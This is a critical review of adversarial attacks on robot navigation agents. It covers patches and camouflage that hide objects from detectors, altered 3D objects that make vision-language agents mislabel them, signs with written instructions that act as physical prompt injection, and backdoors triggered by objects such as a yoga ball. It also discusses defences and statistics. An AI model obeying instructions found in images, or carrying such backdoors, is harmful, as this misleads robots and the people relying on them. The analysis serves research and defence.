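The results behind these averages differ widely between categories. Searches for beds succeeded as often as before. Beds are large, so the detector may still recognise the part a patch doesn't cover, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation. Camouflage worked better than the patch on plants, plausibly because their thin leaves offer little flat surface for a patch, while camouflage recolours the whole plant.

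Plants also account for nearly all of the average drop in success caused by camouflage, which repaints the whole object. The patch reduces success by about 12 points more than camouflage on average, but it is clearly more effective on objects such as the television and less effective on plants. An attacker would therefore have to choose the method according to the object.

Even when the agent found the patched television, it had usually searched for much longer first, which is reflected in the SPL but not in the success rate. With the patch in place, the agent succeeded in 60% of episodes and its SPL was 14.81%, so the successful episodes averaged about 0.25, which corresponds to routes roughly four times as long as the shortest one. With an unaltered television, the successful episodes averaged 0.63, or about 1.6 times the shortest route.

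The final distances are consistent with this. If the successful episodes ended about as close to the television as they do without a patch, the failed ones ended about 4 m away on average, since 0.4 × 4.1 m + 0.6 × 0.04 m is roughly 1.68 m.

PEANUT's success rate without the patch was nearly 95%, which is high for object search with an agent of this generation, so these scenes were probably easy for it. In a harder building, the agent might come across the television only once or twice before running out of steps. The patch could then be more effective, although fewer searches would succeed even without it.

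### Thirty looks at a television

Camouflage made the detector miss the television in 85.12% of views, yet the agent still found it every time because it had many chances to detect it. The agent moves 0.25 m per step, so it takes 20 pictures while walking from 6 m away to 1 m away. When it turns on the spot, an object stays in the picture for two or three frames, because the field of view is 79 degrees and each turn is 30 degrees. One correct detection may be enough to put the television on the map.

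Suppose the detector misses the object in a share $m$ of views, and treat the views as independent. The probability of at least one detection in $n$ views is then

$$1-m^n.$$

| Views of the television | Camouflage ($m$ = 0.8512) | Patch ($m$ = 0.9835) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 2% |
| 10 | 80% | 15% |
| 30 | 99% | 39% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 81% |

With 30 views, which is only a reasonable guess, the agent would detect the camouflaged television at least once in 99% of episodes and the patched one in 39%. The measured success rates were 100% and 60%, close enough to suggest that repeated views explain most of the difference between the two attacks. About 55 views would reproduce the 60% exactly.

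The last few percentage points matter a lot to an attacker. Before the opacity stage, the patch hid the television in 89.26% of views. By the same calculation, the agent would still have a 97% probability of detecting it at least once over 30 independent views. The opacity stage adds only nine points per view but reduces that probability to 39%.

Real views are not independent, which can help either the attacker or the agent. Successive frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will usually work in the next, and 30 frames may be worth only five or ten independent ones. The views in which the patch fails may also lie close together, and then their location matters. For the same share of missed views, almost every agent will find the television if the patch fails in the doorway, but none will if it fails only behind an armchair, where no agent goes.

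The prediction is also very sensitive to the measured share. The 98.35% figure corresponds to two detections in 121 views. A separate comparison in the current version gives 99.17% for the fully optimised patch, which is one detection in 121 views. This difference of one detection lowers the predicted probability of at least one detection in 30 views from 39% to 22%.

An agent could also require several detections before it trusts a label, instead of the single detection the calculation assumes. This would protect it from false sightings but make hiding an object easier. If the agent required two detections in 30 independent views, the probability that it finds the patched television would fall from 39% to about 9%.

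### How many views and episodes

All six percentages in the main detection comparison, and those in the opacity table, fit a test of 121 views, the number given in the first version of the paper, rather than the 100 stated in the current version. They therefore probably come from the original test. If the 121 include the 20 views used to compute the texture, and the patch succeeded in all 20, it hid the television in 99 of the other 101 views, or 98.0%, so the uncertainty about the test set hardly affects the headline figure. It is also unclear how the views were chosen. The first version says they came from object-aware sampling, which keeps only views where the detector finds the object, yet the detector missed the unaltered television in 23 of them. The test may have used a stricter confidence threshold than the sampling.

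The number of episodes matters more. The paper states 100 test episodes per category, which would make every success rate a whole percentage, but several of the published rates are not. They fit samples of 14 to 17 episodes, all from one scene per category, and the rate for chairs fits 12 or 18. With 14 to 17 episodes, one more failure lowers a success rate by six or seven points.

The television's 60% success rate could be 9 successes in 15 episodes. A 95% confidence interval would then run from about 36% to 80%, compared with 50% to 69% for 60 successes in 100. The drop from 15 out of 15 to 9 out of 15 is still unlikely to be chance (p is about 0.02 in Fisher's exact test), so the patch probably does make this television harder to find, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

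The comparison with camouflage is less certain. The average difference of 12 points amounts to about two episodes per category, and for plants the difference is in the opposite direction. Even this may overstate the evidence, because all the episodes in a category take place in the same scene. Fifteen searches for one television provide little information about televisions in rooms with different lamps and furniture.

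The navigation comparison also lacks a random-patch control. Random colours had little effect on detection at any opacity, so a random patch would probably not make many searches fail. *Tex3D* includes a similar control for robot arms. On one group of tasks, random noise on the object raised the failure rate of OpenVLA-OFT, one of the tested models, from 3.8% to 5.4%, while the optimised texture raised it to 76.8%. The same control would have been easy to run in Habitat.

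### Two renderers and no printed patch

Chen and colleagues computed the patch in Mitsuba 3 but ran the agent in Habitat, which cannot render transparent materials. The patch therefore looks more solid in Habitat than in the pictures meant to show how natural it looks. The agent got lost when the more solid patch was in view, and no experiment shows that the more transparent version would have the same effect.

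The change of renderer could have made the attack stronger or weaker. A more opaque patch covers more of the television, which should help hide it, but a renderer without transparency discards the opacity values that the second stage tuned at every point. Lighting also differs, and Chen and colleagues name transfer between renderers as a difficulty. This is another reason to treat the repeated-views calculation as rough, since it combines detection rates for transparent patches, evidently rendered in Mitsuba, with success rates from Habitat.

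They did not test a printed patch. They plan to use a laser printer and transparent film, and they say that patches with varying opacity still need better printing techniques. A dark television screen would be a particularly difficult surface because ordinary laser printers have no white toner, so light colours on clear film would hardly show against black. The attacker could print on white stickers instead, but these would not be transparent.

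*AdvScene* (2026) can test a finished patch more realistically before anyone prints it. It reconstructs a real scene from photographs using 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents surfaces as a cloud of soft coloured blobs. It then takes an image of the patched object from one viewpoint, builds the patch into the reconstruction and renders it from other viewpoints and distances. One of its three test tasks is making an object disappear from a detector's output, which is what Chen and colleagues' patch does. *AdvScene* measures the detector's output in each view but doesn't run a navigating agent, so the effect of repeated views would still need a separate test.

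*Beyond the Patch* (2026), a paper on robot arms, argues that 2D patches work poorly when the viewpoint changes, especially when the camera sits on the robot's wrist and moves with it. It proposes 3D adversarial objects that work consistently from different sides. Changes of viewpoint are also a problem for attacks on an agent that walks around a room. A flat patch on the front of a television looks like a thin sliver from the side, although the screen is also hard to recognise from that angle.

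Chen and colleagues compute each patch for one object. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) describes an attack on robot arms that uses a reusable patch, and the attacker chooses which object to disrupt by where they place the patch. The attack is also meant to work on models whose weights the attacker doesn't have. If the same approach worked in navigation, an attacker could carry one printed sheet into a building and decide there whether to hide the television or the bed. That would be much more practical than an attack that needs a 3D model of the scene in advance.

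The newer results do not yet cover that case. *AdvNav* reviews earlier attacks on navigation and cites Chen and colleagues' patch as its example for object-goal navigation, but its own experiments test instruction following.

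## Objects that mislead agents built on vision-language models

PEANUT's detector recognises a fixed list of categories, so a user can ask for a television but not for "the striped armchair". Agents built on vision-language models don't have this restriction, because they compare camera images with the user's own words. In a paper posted in May 2025, Xie and colleagues attacked four such agents by altering objects in scanned buildings, a method they call Adversarial Object Fusion (AdvOF). In their main example, the agent's model mistakes an altered chair for a table.

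### How these agents find a goal

Some of these agents use CLIP, a vision-language model with one encoder for images and one for text. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers, called features. CLIP is trained to produce similar features for a picture and a matching description, so a picture of a chair has features close to those of the word "chair".

Xie and colleagues describe an agent that uses this similarity to find places. A large language model first picks out the landmarks in the instruction and an action for each. Meanwhile, the agent builds a cloud of 3D points from its colour and depth images and stores the image features in a semantic map. Each cell holds a list of numbers instead of the category labels in PEANUT's map. To find a landmark $\ell$, such as "chair", the agent computes the word's features $e(\ell)$ and picks the cell whose features $\mathcal{M}_{ij}$ match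 them best:

$$(i^*,j^*)=\arg\max_{i,j}\;\mathrm{sim}\big(\mathcal{M}_{ij},\,e(\ell)\big).$$

It then moves towards that cell. If the landmark isn't in view, it explores.

The four agents use the idea differently. VLMaps attaches features to a 3D reconstruction of the building. CLIP-Fields trains a model of the scene that links positions to features. CoWs adapts existing vision-language models to search for objects named in words, without training on the search task. ORION looks for personal items, such as a particular person's mug, and can talk with the user during the search.

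One mislabelled object can cause two different errors. The invented scores below show how well three places match the words "chair" and "table" before and after an attack on the chair.

| Place on the map | "chair", before | "chair", after | "table", before | "table", after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered chair | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Stool in the hall | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Dining table | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

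Before the attack, the agent finds both the chair and the table. Afterwards, it finds the stool in the hall when a user asks for the chair, and the chair when a user asks for the table.

Only the ranking of the scores matters, so lowering the chair's score is not always enough. If the hall had no stool, the chair would still rank first, with 0.15 against 0.14 for the dining table, and the agent would go to the right place. An attacker who wants the agent to miss the chair therefore benefits if something else in the building resembles a chair.

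### Picking out one chair

The attacker starts with recorded colour and depth images of the building and has to find every view of the chosen object. Xie and colleagues automate this, using LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, to identify the frames that contain a chair. Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts text, then draws a box around each chair, and the segmentation model SAM traces its outline.

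At this stage, the attacker has many outlines but doesn't know which belong to the same chair. The depth images give each outlined pixel a 3D position, and a clustering algorithm groups positions that lie close together. In a room with two chairs, the outlines from dozens of frames should fall into two clusters. Xie and colleagues choose one cluster at random as the object to attack. When they instead used the 2D outlines directly, the positions were disordered and didn't match the object's real place in the room.

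They then add noise to the chosen points, within the 32/255 limit described earlier. One part of the loss keeps the altered object close to the original by penalising changes in colour and shape. The change in shape is measured by the Chamfer distance, which sums the squared distance from each point in either version to the nearest point in the other.

The shape penalty would be zero if only the colours changed, so the attack can probably also move points. Moved points would be much harder to reproduce on a real chair than new colours. Xie and colleagues mention painting and 3D printing, but they give a single limit for the noise and don't report how much of the effect comes from colour alone.

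### From "chair" to "table"

The rest of the loss acts on the encoder's features. In the simpler version of the attack, the agent only has to stop recognising the chair. Let $A$ be the similarity between the features of the altered chair and the original one, $B$ the similarity between the altered chair and the word "chair", and $G$ the similarity between the background's features before and after the change. The attacker minimises

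$$L = A + 0.5\,B - 0.01\,G.$$

The first two terms push the object away from its old appearance and name. The name matters because these agents search with words, and noise that only made the chair look different from its earlier picture could still leave it close to the word "chair".

To make the model mistake the chair for a table, the attacker also needs a picture of a table. $A$ now measures how similar the altered chair is to that picture, and $B$ measures how similar it is to the word "table". Both terms get a minus sign, so minimising the loss increases both similarities.

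The comparison to the picture may fail as published. The formula sets all features outside each object's outline to zero, then compares the two sets of features position by position. If the chair is on the left of one frame and the table is on the right of the other, every product contains a zero, so the similarity is zero and the attacker gets no gradient. The program presumably lines up the two objects or otherwise avoids this, but the paper doesn't explain how.

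The attack includes the background term because an encoder combines information from the whole image, so recolouring a chair can change the features of the wall behind it. Xie and colleagues found that an attack without this term disturbed the predictions for the background. That would make the attack easier to notice, since the robot would also fail on tasks unrelated to the chair.

The weight of 0.01 makes this a very mild penalty, though. Suppose an update lowers $A$ from 0.90 to 0.50, $B$ from 0.30 to 0.10 and $G$ from 1.00 to 0.95. The loss falls from 1.04 to about 0.54, and the damage to the background adds only 0.0005 to it. The term can help choose between patterns that fool the model about equally well, but it can hardly rule out a pattern that fools the model much better and also damages the background. The background looks intact in the paper's pictures, perhaps partly because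 the attack never changes background pixels.

### Weighting views by visibility

Like the other attacks on objects, AdvOF has to work from many positions. Xie and colleagues give more weight to views that show the object clearly. If $s_v$ is the detection score in view $v$ and $N_v/N$ is the object's pixel share, the weight is

$$w_v=\frac{s_v+N_v/N}{\sum_{u}\left(s_u+N_u/N\right)}.$$

For example, a close view with a score of 0.9 and a pixel share of 0.6 has a raw weight of 1.5, and a distant view with a score of 0.5 and a pixel share of 0.1 has a raw weight of 0.6. Dividing each raw weight by their sum, 2.1, gives final weights of about 0.71 and 0.29.

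Because the formula adds the two quantities, the distant view still has a fair amount of influence. Multiplying them would give 0.54 and 0.05, and the close view would get about 92% of the weight. Xie and colleagues set the detector's threshold at 0.40. If $s_v$ is that detector's score, every raw weight lies between 0.4 and 2, so no view can have more than five times the weight of another.

Liu and colleagues also weighted views in their attack on question answering, but by how strongly each view influenced the agent's answer. Those weights can only be computed for a particular question and route. An attacker who weights views by visibility needs neither, and so can prepare a chair without knowing what users will ask for.

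However, the clearest views may not be the most important. An agent that is still searching often has to decide from across the room whether to approach an object. If it correctly identifies the chair from four metres away and heads for it, an attack that works very well at one metre may come too late. Xie and colleagues show an example that works in four views, from long range to close up, but they don't compare their weights with ones based on where agents walk.

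### Rejecting updates that undo earlier work

AdvOF handles the views one after another, and after each update it checks what has happened to the view before.

The first check compares the noise in the previous view before and after the update. If the mean squared difference is 0.01 or more, the attack rejects the update, lowers the current view's weight and tries again. The second check compares the loss in the previous view. If the loss has changed by 0.05 or more, the attack discards the update, reduces the noise limit and redraws the object. After a set number of failures, it leaves that view out.

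On a colour scale from 0 to 1, a mean squared difference of 0.01 corresponds to a typical change of 0.1 per value. Since the noise limit is about 0.125, the first check catches only drastic changes. An update that shifts every value by 0.05 has a mean squared difference of 0.0025 and passes.

The second check is probably the more important one, but oddly it uses only the size of the change in the previous view's loss and ignores its direction. If an update reduces that loss from 0.54 to 0.47, the attack has become stronger in both views, yet the rule discards the update because 0.07 is above the threshold. Discarding such updates may still make the optimisation more stable.

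Both checks also cover only the view immediately before, so an update for the third view could undo the progress made on the first without triggering either check. This matters less if the views follow a path around the chair, because neighbouring views share most of their points and distant ones share few. Xie and colleagues say the procedure helps the optimisation settle.

### Twenty buildings per agent

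For each agent and dataset, Xie and colleagues chose 20 scenes at random, then 10 objects in each scene and 10 instructions for each object. This gives 200 objects and 2,000 object-instruction pairs. The scenes come from Matterport3D and HM3D, and the agents run in Habitat. An episode succeeds if the agent stops within 1 m of the target.

This sample is much broader than the one in the television experiment, which had one scene for each kind of object. The 2,000 episodes are not independent, because each altered object appears in ten of them and each building in a hundred. Still, a result that holds across 200 objects is unlikely to depend on one unusual lamp or sofa.

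The AdvOF paper compared its attack with two attacks on images and two on 3D objects. MF adds noise to the whole image to make a vision-language model give a chosen response, and AdvCLIP adds a patch. The 3D attacks were Liu and colleagues' spatiotemporal attack and TT3D, which optimises an object's texture and shape so that the attack transfers to other models. All the main tests were white-box.

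The researchers ran episodes that involve the altered object and "normal" episodes that don't. The normal episodes evidently also take place in the altered scenes, since some attacks reduce success there too. A good attack on one chair should make the agent fail at tasks that require that chair without affecting its other tasks.

Xie and colleagues report that AdvOF was the most effective attack on all four agents and did little harm to normal episodes. MF barely affected the chosen objects but considerably reduced success in normal episodes, as one would expect from noise spread over the whole image.

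In one example, the model identifies a chair correctly with a confidence of 0.44 when there is no attack. MF lowers that confidence only to 0.41, and AdvCLIP lowers it to 0.13. AdvOF makes the model identify the chair as a table with a confidence of 0.81, well above its original confidence in the correct label. Xie and colleagues chose to show this example, so it is little evidence of how often relabelling works this well.

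The perception module was also tested on 20 images of each object from new viewpoints, to check that wrong labels had caused the failed episodes. The two image attacks failed on these images, the two 3D attacks worked inconsistently, and AdvOF remained fairly reliable.

These comparisons probably favour AdvOF somewhat. MF was designed for attackers who don't have the model's weights, AdvCLIP for attackers who don't know what task the model will perform, and TT3D for transfer between models. All three give up some strength against a known model so that they can be used more widely. AdvOF was computed directly against the encoder it was tested on, and is considerably weaker against an agent with a different vision-language model. A stricter baseline would be an ordinary white-box attack on the object's points that gives every view the same weight. In the closest experiment, Xie and colleagues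 removed parts of their method in turn and concluded that the fusion step contributes.

The attack may affect normal episodes more than the average suggests. If a chair matches the word "table" with a confidence of 0.81, it should also attract agents that are looking for a real table. Success in normal episodes would then depend on how many of the instructions mention tables, and Xie and colleagues don't report results for those instructions separately.

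### Early landmarks and unfamiliar routes

Many instructions name several goals in order, for example "go to the sofa, then the plant, then the sink". Xie and colleagues altered objects at different places in this order and found that altering earlier ones did more damage. An agent that goes to the wrong sofa may end up in a part of the building where it is unlikely to find the plant or the sink, so it can miss all three goals. Altering the sink affects only the last goal.

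The spatiotemporal attack optimises textures using the views in an agent's recorded history. Xie and colleagues report that it works when the agent follows a similar trajectory but poorly when an instruction leads to a different one. For example, an agent going from the hall to the kitchen may see only the back of a chair. If another instruction brings the agent in from the balcony, it sees the front, which the attack has hardly optimised. Against HAMT, Yang and colleagues' textures also worked better on the instructions and routes used to compute them than on new ones.

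The history may also matter less for these agents than for the one Liu and colleagues attacked. That agent answered from its last five frames, so the frames on one route determined the answer. A map stores features from every position the robot has visited and keeps them for later tasks, so an attacker who knows only one route sees a small part of what goes into the map.

The spatiotemporal method is harder to judge from this comparison because some of its weakness may come from the change of task. The original version repainted several objects in the room to change an answer, whereas here the method had to change the label of a single object. Xie and colleagues gave it the object they had already located in 3D and otherwise followed the original procedure.

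### Edited recordings

Besides the missing lighting described earlier, testing AdvOF on a map rebuilt from edited recordings has other limitations.

If the rebuilt map uses the same frames as the optimisation, the attack on the map is tested from the same camera positions it was optimised for. A robot that mapped the building on its own would take its pictures from other positions. The tests with 20 new viewpoints per object partly address this concern, but they cover only recognition, not whole episodes in which an agent maps the room from new positions and then acts on that map.

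An agent that uses a finished map also has little chance to correct itself. PEANUT could still recognise the patched television on a later look, but here the data is altered before the agent starts. The agent may therefore do worse than it would if it kept updating its map.

In practice, the experiment is closer to an attack that tampers with the recordings a robot learns a building from. Islam, Salman and colleagues studied that kind of attack directly in *Malicious Path Manipulations via Exploitation of Representation Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language Navigation Systems* (2024). They changed images imperceptibly so that a vision-language model assigned those images the features of completely different images or of unrelated text. By editing a small number of images, they could make a robot follow a route of their choice when a command depended on several landmarks.

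They also found a way to detect the edits. Adding random noise changes the features of an edited image much more than those of an ordinary image, so a robot's operator could screen the recordings before building the map. The same test might catch some of AdvOF's objects, because random noise weakened them more than changes in brightness did, but it might miss many of them, since Xie and colleagues optimise for a range of views and not for a single image.

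A physical attack is still plausible. The attacker needs the weights of CLIP's image and text encoders, which anyone can download, but not those of the language model that reads the instructions. They also need colour and depth recordings of the room, which a visitor could make with a suitable phone. The pattern has not been tested on a real chair.

### More recent agents

The four agents, from 2023 and 2024, use a vision-language model mainly to match words with places. In MapGPT, by contrast, a large model also chooses each move and could in principle detect that a table in front of a desk is out of place.

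Li and Jiang attacked MapGPT in 2026 by adding noise to its camera frames, in tests across 11 indoor scenes. The attack success rate was 65.96% with one underlying model and 87.30% with the other, compared with 49.70% for HAMT. The larger models therefore gave MapGPT no visible protection against this attack. But the noise covered the whole frame, whereas an altered chair would leave most of the scene unchanged.

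Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *AdvEDM* that attacks which disrupt most of an image often fail against agents built on vision-language models, because the model's view of the scene no longer fits its task and it produces an invalid output that the robot cannot carry out. They instead remove one object from what the model perceives, or add one, and preserve the rest, so that the model makes a valid but wrong decision.

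AdvOF's background term serves a similar purpose, although Xie and colleagues introduced it to protect other labels on the map. *AdvEDM* concerns driving and robot arms, and it edits images instead of furniture. If its argument also holds indoors, a model like MapGPT's might be easier to mislead with one convincing false table than with noise throughout the room. A test would need to include the altered chair in the panoramas MapGPT receives and let the agent look at it again from its next position.

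## Added objects that carry text or trigger a backdoor

A model that chooses a robot's moves from camera images can often read words in those images. An attacker can therefore write an instruction on an ordinary object and leave it where the robot will see it, without having to optimise a texture. An attacker with access to the model's training can instead plant a backdoor triggered by an ordinary object, such as a yoga ball.

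### Finding a place for the sign

The first method is a form of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it was asked to process. In *Extended to Reality*, Li and Chen (2026) put whiteboards, notes and billboards with such instructions into 3D scenes to try to make a model describe the scene wrongly, for example by calling a suburban street a library.

The attacker starts with a fixed text and looks for the best position and orientation of the object, $\Theta$. Each candidate gets the score

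$$J(\Theta)=Y(\Theta)-0.3\,V(\Theta),$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the model gives the description the attacker wants and 0 if it doesn't. $V$ runs from 0 for a placement that looks fully realistic to 1 for one that looks completely unrealistic, such as a whiteboard floating in mid-air. The attacker gets both values from a model of their own, called the critic. A successful placement scores at least 0.7 and a failed one at most 0, so when the critic tests every candidate, realism only helps choose between placements that work.

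To save queries, the attack reuses earlier results. A model proposes four placements in front of the camera, and the attack measures how similar each one is to every placement $i$ it has already tested:

$$S_i(\Theta)=\exp\left(-\frac{d_p^2}{\sigma_p^2}-\frac{d_r^2}{\sigma_\theta^2}\right).$$

Here $d_p$ is the distance between the two positions, $d_r$ is the angle between the two orientations, $\sigma_p$ is 0.3 m and $\sigma_\theta$ is 30 degrees. If the similarities add up to less than 0.2, the critic tests the new placement. Otherwise, the attack estimates its score from the earlier ones. For example, if the only earlier placement nearby is 0.3 m away at the same angle, the similarity is about 0.37 and the attack uses the estimate. If it also differs by 30 degrees, the similarity is about 0.14 and the critic runs a new test.

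### Success per picture

Li and Chen used virtual models of an office, a home and a suburban neighbourhood. On the "robot route", a camera took pictures in eight directions at each of 50 points. On the "human route", it took 400 pictures while a person moved freely. A model other than the critic then described the pictures.

Across three pairs of models, the attack succeeded in 57.5% to 66.5% of pictures, compared with 28.8% to 54.1% when the critic proposed only one placement. In the home, the rates were 44.1% to 66.9%. The attack counted as a failure if the reply mentioned the sign but still described the scene correctly.

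These rates probably don't describe one whiteboard that stays in place. A camera with a 90-degree field of view would see a given object in about two of the eight directions, so a fixed sign could affect at most a quarter of the pictures on the robot route. The researchers presumably chose a new placement for each picture or left out pictures without the sign. Either way, the rates measure the chance that a well-placed sign works in a given view, which is higher than the chance that it works at a random moment in a robot's journey.

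Explicit commands to ignore the model's instructions succeeded in 66.9% of cases, while a sign that only implied a different location succeeded in 44.6%. The implicit sign looked more natural in the scene, so an attacker who wants a sign that people are less likely to question has to accept a lower success rate.

For the physical trials, the researchers wrote the text on real objects and put them where the critic suggested. The two target models gave the attacker's description for 52.3% and 55.8% of 216 pictures, which included copies altered by changes such as blur and different brightness. The total is consistent with 36 photographs and five altered copies of each, a fairly small sample. The models only had to describe the pictures, so the trials did not test whether a robot would go the wrong way.

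### Reading a sign from a moving robot

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, came closer to navigation by testing ten models in Habitat and six on a wheeled vehicle, in offices and other indoor spaces and on a road. The vehicle's model received pictures from four directions and chose actions such as moving forward, turning or stopping.

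The attacker doesn't need the model's weights or the user's request. A language model writes many candidate texts that address the agent by name. The attacker pastes these into pictures at random sizes and angles, and keeps the text that an open vision-language model reads most reliably. The attacker then uses CLIP's attention maps, averaged over several frames, to choose where to put a sign with that text. In a small trial, all four models followed text addressed to the right name and ignored text addressed to the wrong one.

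In Habitat, the attack on navigation succeeded in 71% to 98% of tests for nine of the ten models, and in 29% for the smallest Claude model. On the vehicle, the rates were 80% to 98%. An attack counted as successful if the target word appeared in the model's reply. This is a looser test than Li and Chen's, because a reply that mentions the sign could count as a success even if the model doesn't follow it. The test also doesn't measure whether the vehicle missed its destination. The models date from around 2024, so the exact rates may be out of date.

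Distance had a large effect on the real vehicle.

| Distance to the sign | GPT-4o | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 93% | 81–99% |
| 2 m | 91% | 67–98% |
| 3 m | 82% | 50–89% |
| 4 m | 70% | 36–71% |
| 5 m | 36% | 5–36% |

Distance matters mostly because it makes the sign look smaller. When the distance doubles, a sign covers a quarter as much of the picture, so one that fills 13% at 2 m fills about 3% at 4 m. In Habitat, reducing the sign from 13% to 3% of the picture lowered the attack's success rate from 93–98% to 0–38%. An attacker can compensate with larger lettering, but a poster that a robot can read from across a lobby is also easy for people to read.

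Ling and colleagues call the attack highly robust to viewing angle, but their physical results support this only up to about 45 degrees. The attack succeeded in 53% to 82% of physical tests at that angle, but in only 3% to 31% at 60 degrees. Results in the Habitat simulator were much higher for GPT-4o, which followed the sign at 60 degrees in 76% of simulated tests but only 12% of tests on the vehicle. A sign on a corridor wall could therefore be much less effective than one at the end of the corridor, because a robot sees it at a steep angle for much of its approach.

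### Filtering out text

A robot's developers could tell the model to ignore instructions in images. Li and Chen tried this and several other defences against their attack.

| Defence | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1% | 65.1% |
| Prompt to ignore instructions in the image | 48.6% | 43.4% |
| Prompt designed to catch malicious pop-ups | 43.3% | 40.7% |
| Check for floating or oddly turned objects | 41.6% | 39.3% |
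| Check that the object looks consistent across frames | 50.9% | 50.4% |

They also asked a model to output a code word whenever a picture contained an instruction. The model missed every sign, evidently because it followed the signs instead of the request to report them. It also output the code word for 13.9% of clean pictures.

Masking all text in the image before it reaches the model was the strongest defence Ling and colleagues tried, but it also stops a robot from reading room numbers or exit signs. Masking only suspicious keywords preserves more of this information, but an attacker can avoid those words. *CHAI* (2025), which uses optimised signs against drones and driving systems, argues that the agent should judge whether an instruction suits its task and surroundings. That seems a better aim than removing all text, although it relies on the same kind of model that the signs mislead.

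Screening for harmful requests doesn't solve the problem either. *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested instructions written on walls in simulated scenes. The attack made agents plan harmful actions in 75% of cases with Qwen3-VL and 59% with GPT-4o. With two existing defences, it still succeeded in 52% and 65% of cases. Many of the signs imitated emergency notices, which a robot in a real building might have good reason to follow.

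### Training an agent to stop at a yoga ball

A backdoor works even on agents that can't read text. *Everyday Object Meets Vision-and-Language Navigation Agent via Backdoor* (He, Chen and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) presents one for instruction-following agents. The attacker trains a model that navigates normally but stops when it sees a chosen object, then uploads the model for others to download. The paper used a yoga ball, a wall painting and a door as triggers.

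During training, they pasted a photograph of the trigger at random positions into 20% of the data and labelled stopping as the correct action. This alone made HAMT stop at the ball in only 75% of tests, because its image encoder barely distinguished pictures with the ball from others. They therefore retrained the encoder with two losses:

$$L_{\mathrm{anc}}=1-\cos(f_{\mathrm{ball}},f_{\mathrm{stop}}),\qquad L_{\mathrm{con}}=1-\cos(f_{\mathrm{old}},f_{\mathrm{new}}).$$

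The first makes the features of a picture with the ball resemble those of the word "Stop". The second keeps the features of an ordinary picture close to what the original encoder produced. Reinforcement learning then improves navigation, with an extra reward for stopping at the trigger and a penalty for walking on.

| Training of HAMT | Stops at the ball | Success in normal navigation |
|---|---|---|
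| Stop labels only | 75% | 57.34% |
| Stop labels and first loss | 2% | 40.05% |
| Stop labels and both losses | 100% | 56.04% |
| Both losses, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 73% | 66.52% |
| Both losses, then reinforcement learning with the altered reward | 100% | 66.18% |

With only the first loss, the encoder gave nearly every picture the features of "Stop", so the agent could no longer tell the ball from anything else. Ordinary reinforcement learning partly removed the backdoor because it rewards an agent for continuing to its destination. This suggests that retraining a downloaded model on clean data might weaken a backdoor, although nearly three-quarters of the effect remained here.

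All three triggers stopped both HAMT and a second agent, RecBert, in every test. HAMT's ordinary success rate was 65.90% without a backdoor and between 65.15% and 66.18% with one, so a user who checked a backdoored model's ordinary performance would find nothing wrong. The agent trained to stop at one particular door kept its usual success rate in other buildings, which presumably contain many doors, so it must have learned something specific to that door.

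The perfect stop rate comes from few independent cases. The yoga-ball test has 52 instructions, but people wrote only 12, and ChatGPT rephrased those to produce the other 40. Twelve stops out of 12 would be compatible with a true rate as low as about 74%. The instructions also all concern one ball in one building. A broader test, with the ball pasted into scenes along 99 other routes, gave a stop rate of 97%.

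He and colleagues call these triggers physical because the objects were already in the Matterport3D buildings when they were photographed. The experiments used no robot. The agent saw the objects in photographs of buildings outside its training set, and the test moved it along the correct route so that it would encounter the trigger.

### Triggers that start a new task

Later work made the agent do more than stop. In *BEAT*, Zhan, Ha and colleagues (2025) trained household agents built on vision-language models to switch tasks when a trigger appeared. For example, an agent that saw a knife was supposed to pick it up and put it on the sofa. Successful attacks took nine steps on average.

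Ordinary fine-tuning on normal and malicious examples caused false alarms, with one model starting the malicious task in 81.3% of episodes that had no trigger. Zhan and colleagues then trained the model on pairs of pictures that differed only in whether the trigger was present, so that it would prefer the malicious action when it saw the trigger and the normal action otherwise. False alarms fell to zero, and the attacker's task succeeded in 59.2% to 80.8% of tests.

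The trigger also worked in 92.3% of tests with knives in places such as bathrooms and gardens, where the training data had none. In one of the two simulators, most failures happened because the agent didn't react to the trigger, sometimes because the vase was small or partly hidden. *BadVLA* (2025) extends object triggers, including a mug, to robot arms.

### What each attacker needs

| | Optimised texture | Readable sign | Trained trigger |
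|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Weights, or a substitute model | None, but the model must read text | Control of its training |
| Preparation in the building | A 3D model or scan of the object | A clear place for the sign | A matching object |
| Distance and angle | Best from views used to compute it | Weak beyond about 4 m or 45 degrees | Little tested; small or hidden triggers can fail |

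Training access is the hardest of these to get for a particular robot, because its owner has to install the attacker's model. The attacker doesn't always need the weights, though. Zhan and colleagues put a weaker backdoor into GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The attacker may not need to enter the building either, because a photograph of a painting that already hangs there is enough to train the agent to stop in front of it.

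Attacks also seem more reliable when the attacker controls training. Yang and colleagues' recoloured furniture stopped an unmodified HAMT in 75.98% of new Room-to-Room episodes, compared with 100% for the backdoored version. The two tests used different objects and routes, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

More time in view hurts an attacker who wants to hide a television, but it usually helps one who wants the agent to stop, because a sign or trigger may need to work only once. With GPT-4o's rates at 5, 4 and 3 m, and treating the three views as independent, the chance that a sign works at least once is

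$$1-0.64\times0.30\times0.18\approx0.97.$$

For the Llama model, the same calculation gives about 0.70. Real views are less independent than the calculation assumes. A robot that only pauses could continue at the next step, but if an agent's stop action ends the episode, one successful attack is enough to end it.

### Placed and pasted objects

These calculations assume that the object stays in one place as the robot moves. In a 3D scene, a sign looks larger as the agent approaches, looks narrower from the side and disappears behind a door. A picture pasted into the agent's view has whatever size and angle the experimenter gives it, and it may be missing from the next view. In *BadNAVer*, for instance, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) insert an object into a single view at one navigation point, while the attack itself is in the instruction given to the agent.

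Some experiments also leave out the image. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) simulates a sign by adding its text directly to the list of things the robot has observed. This tests whether the language model follows the text, but the robot never has to read it from a camera image, so distance and angle have no effect.

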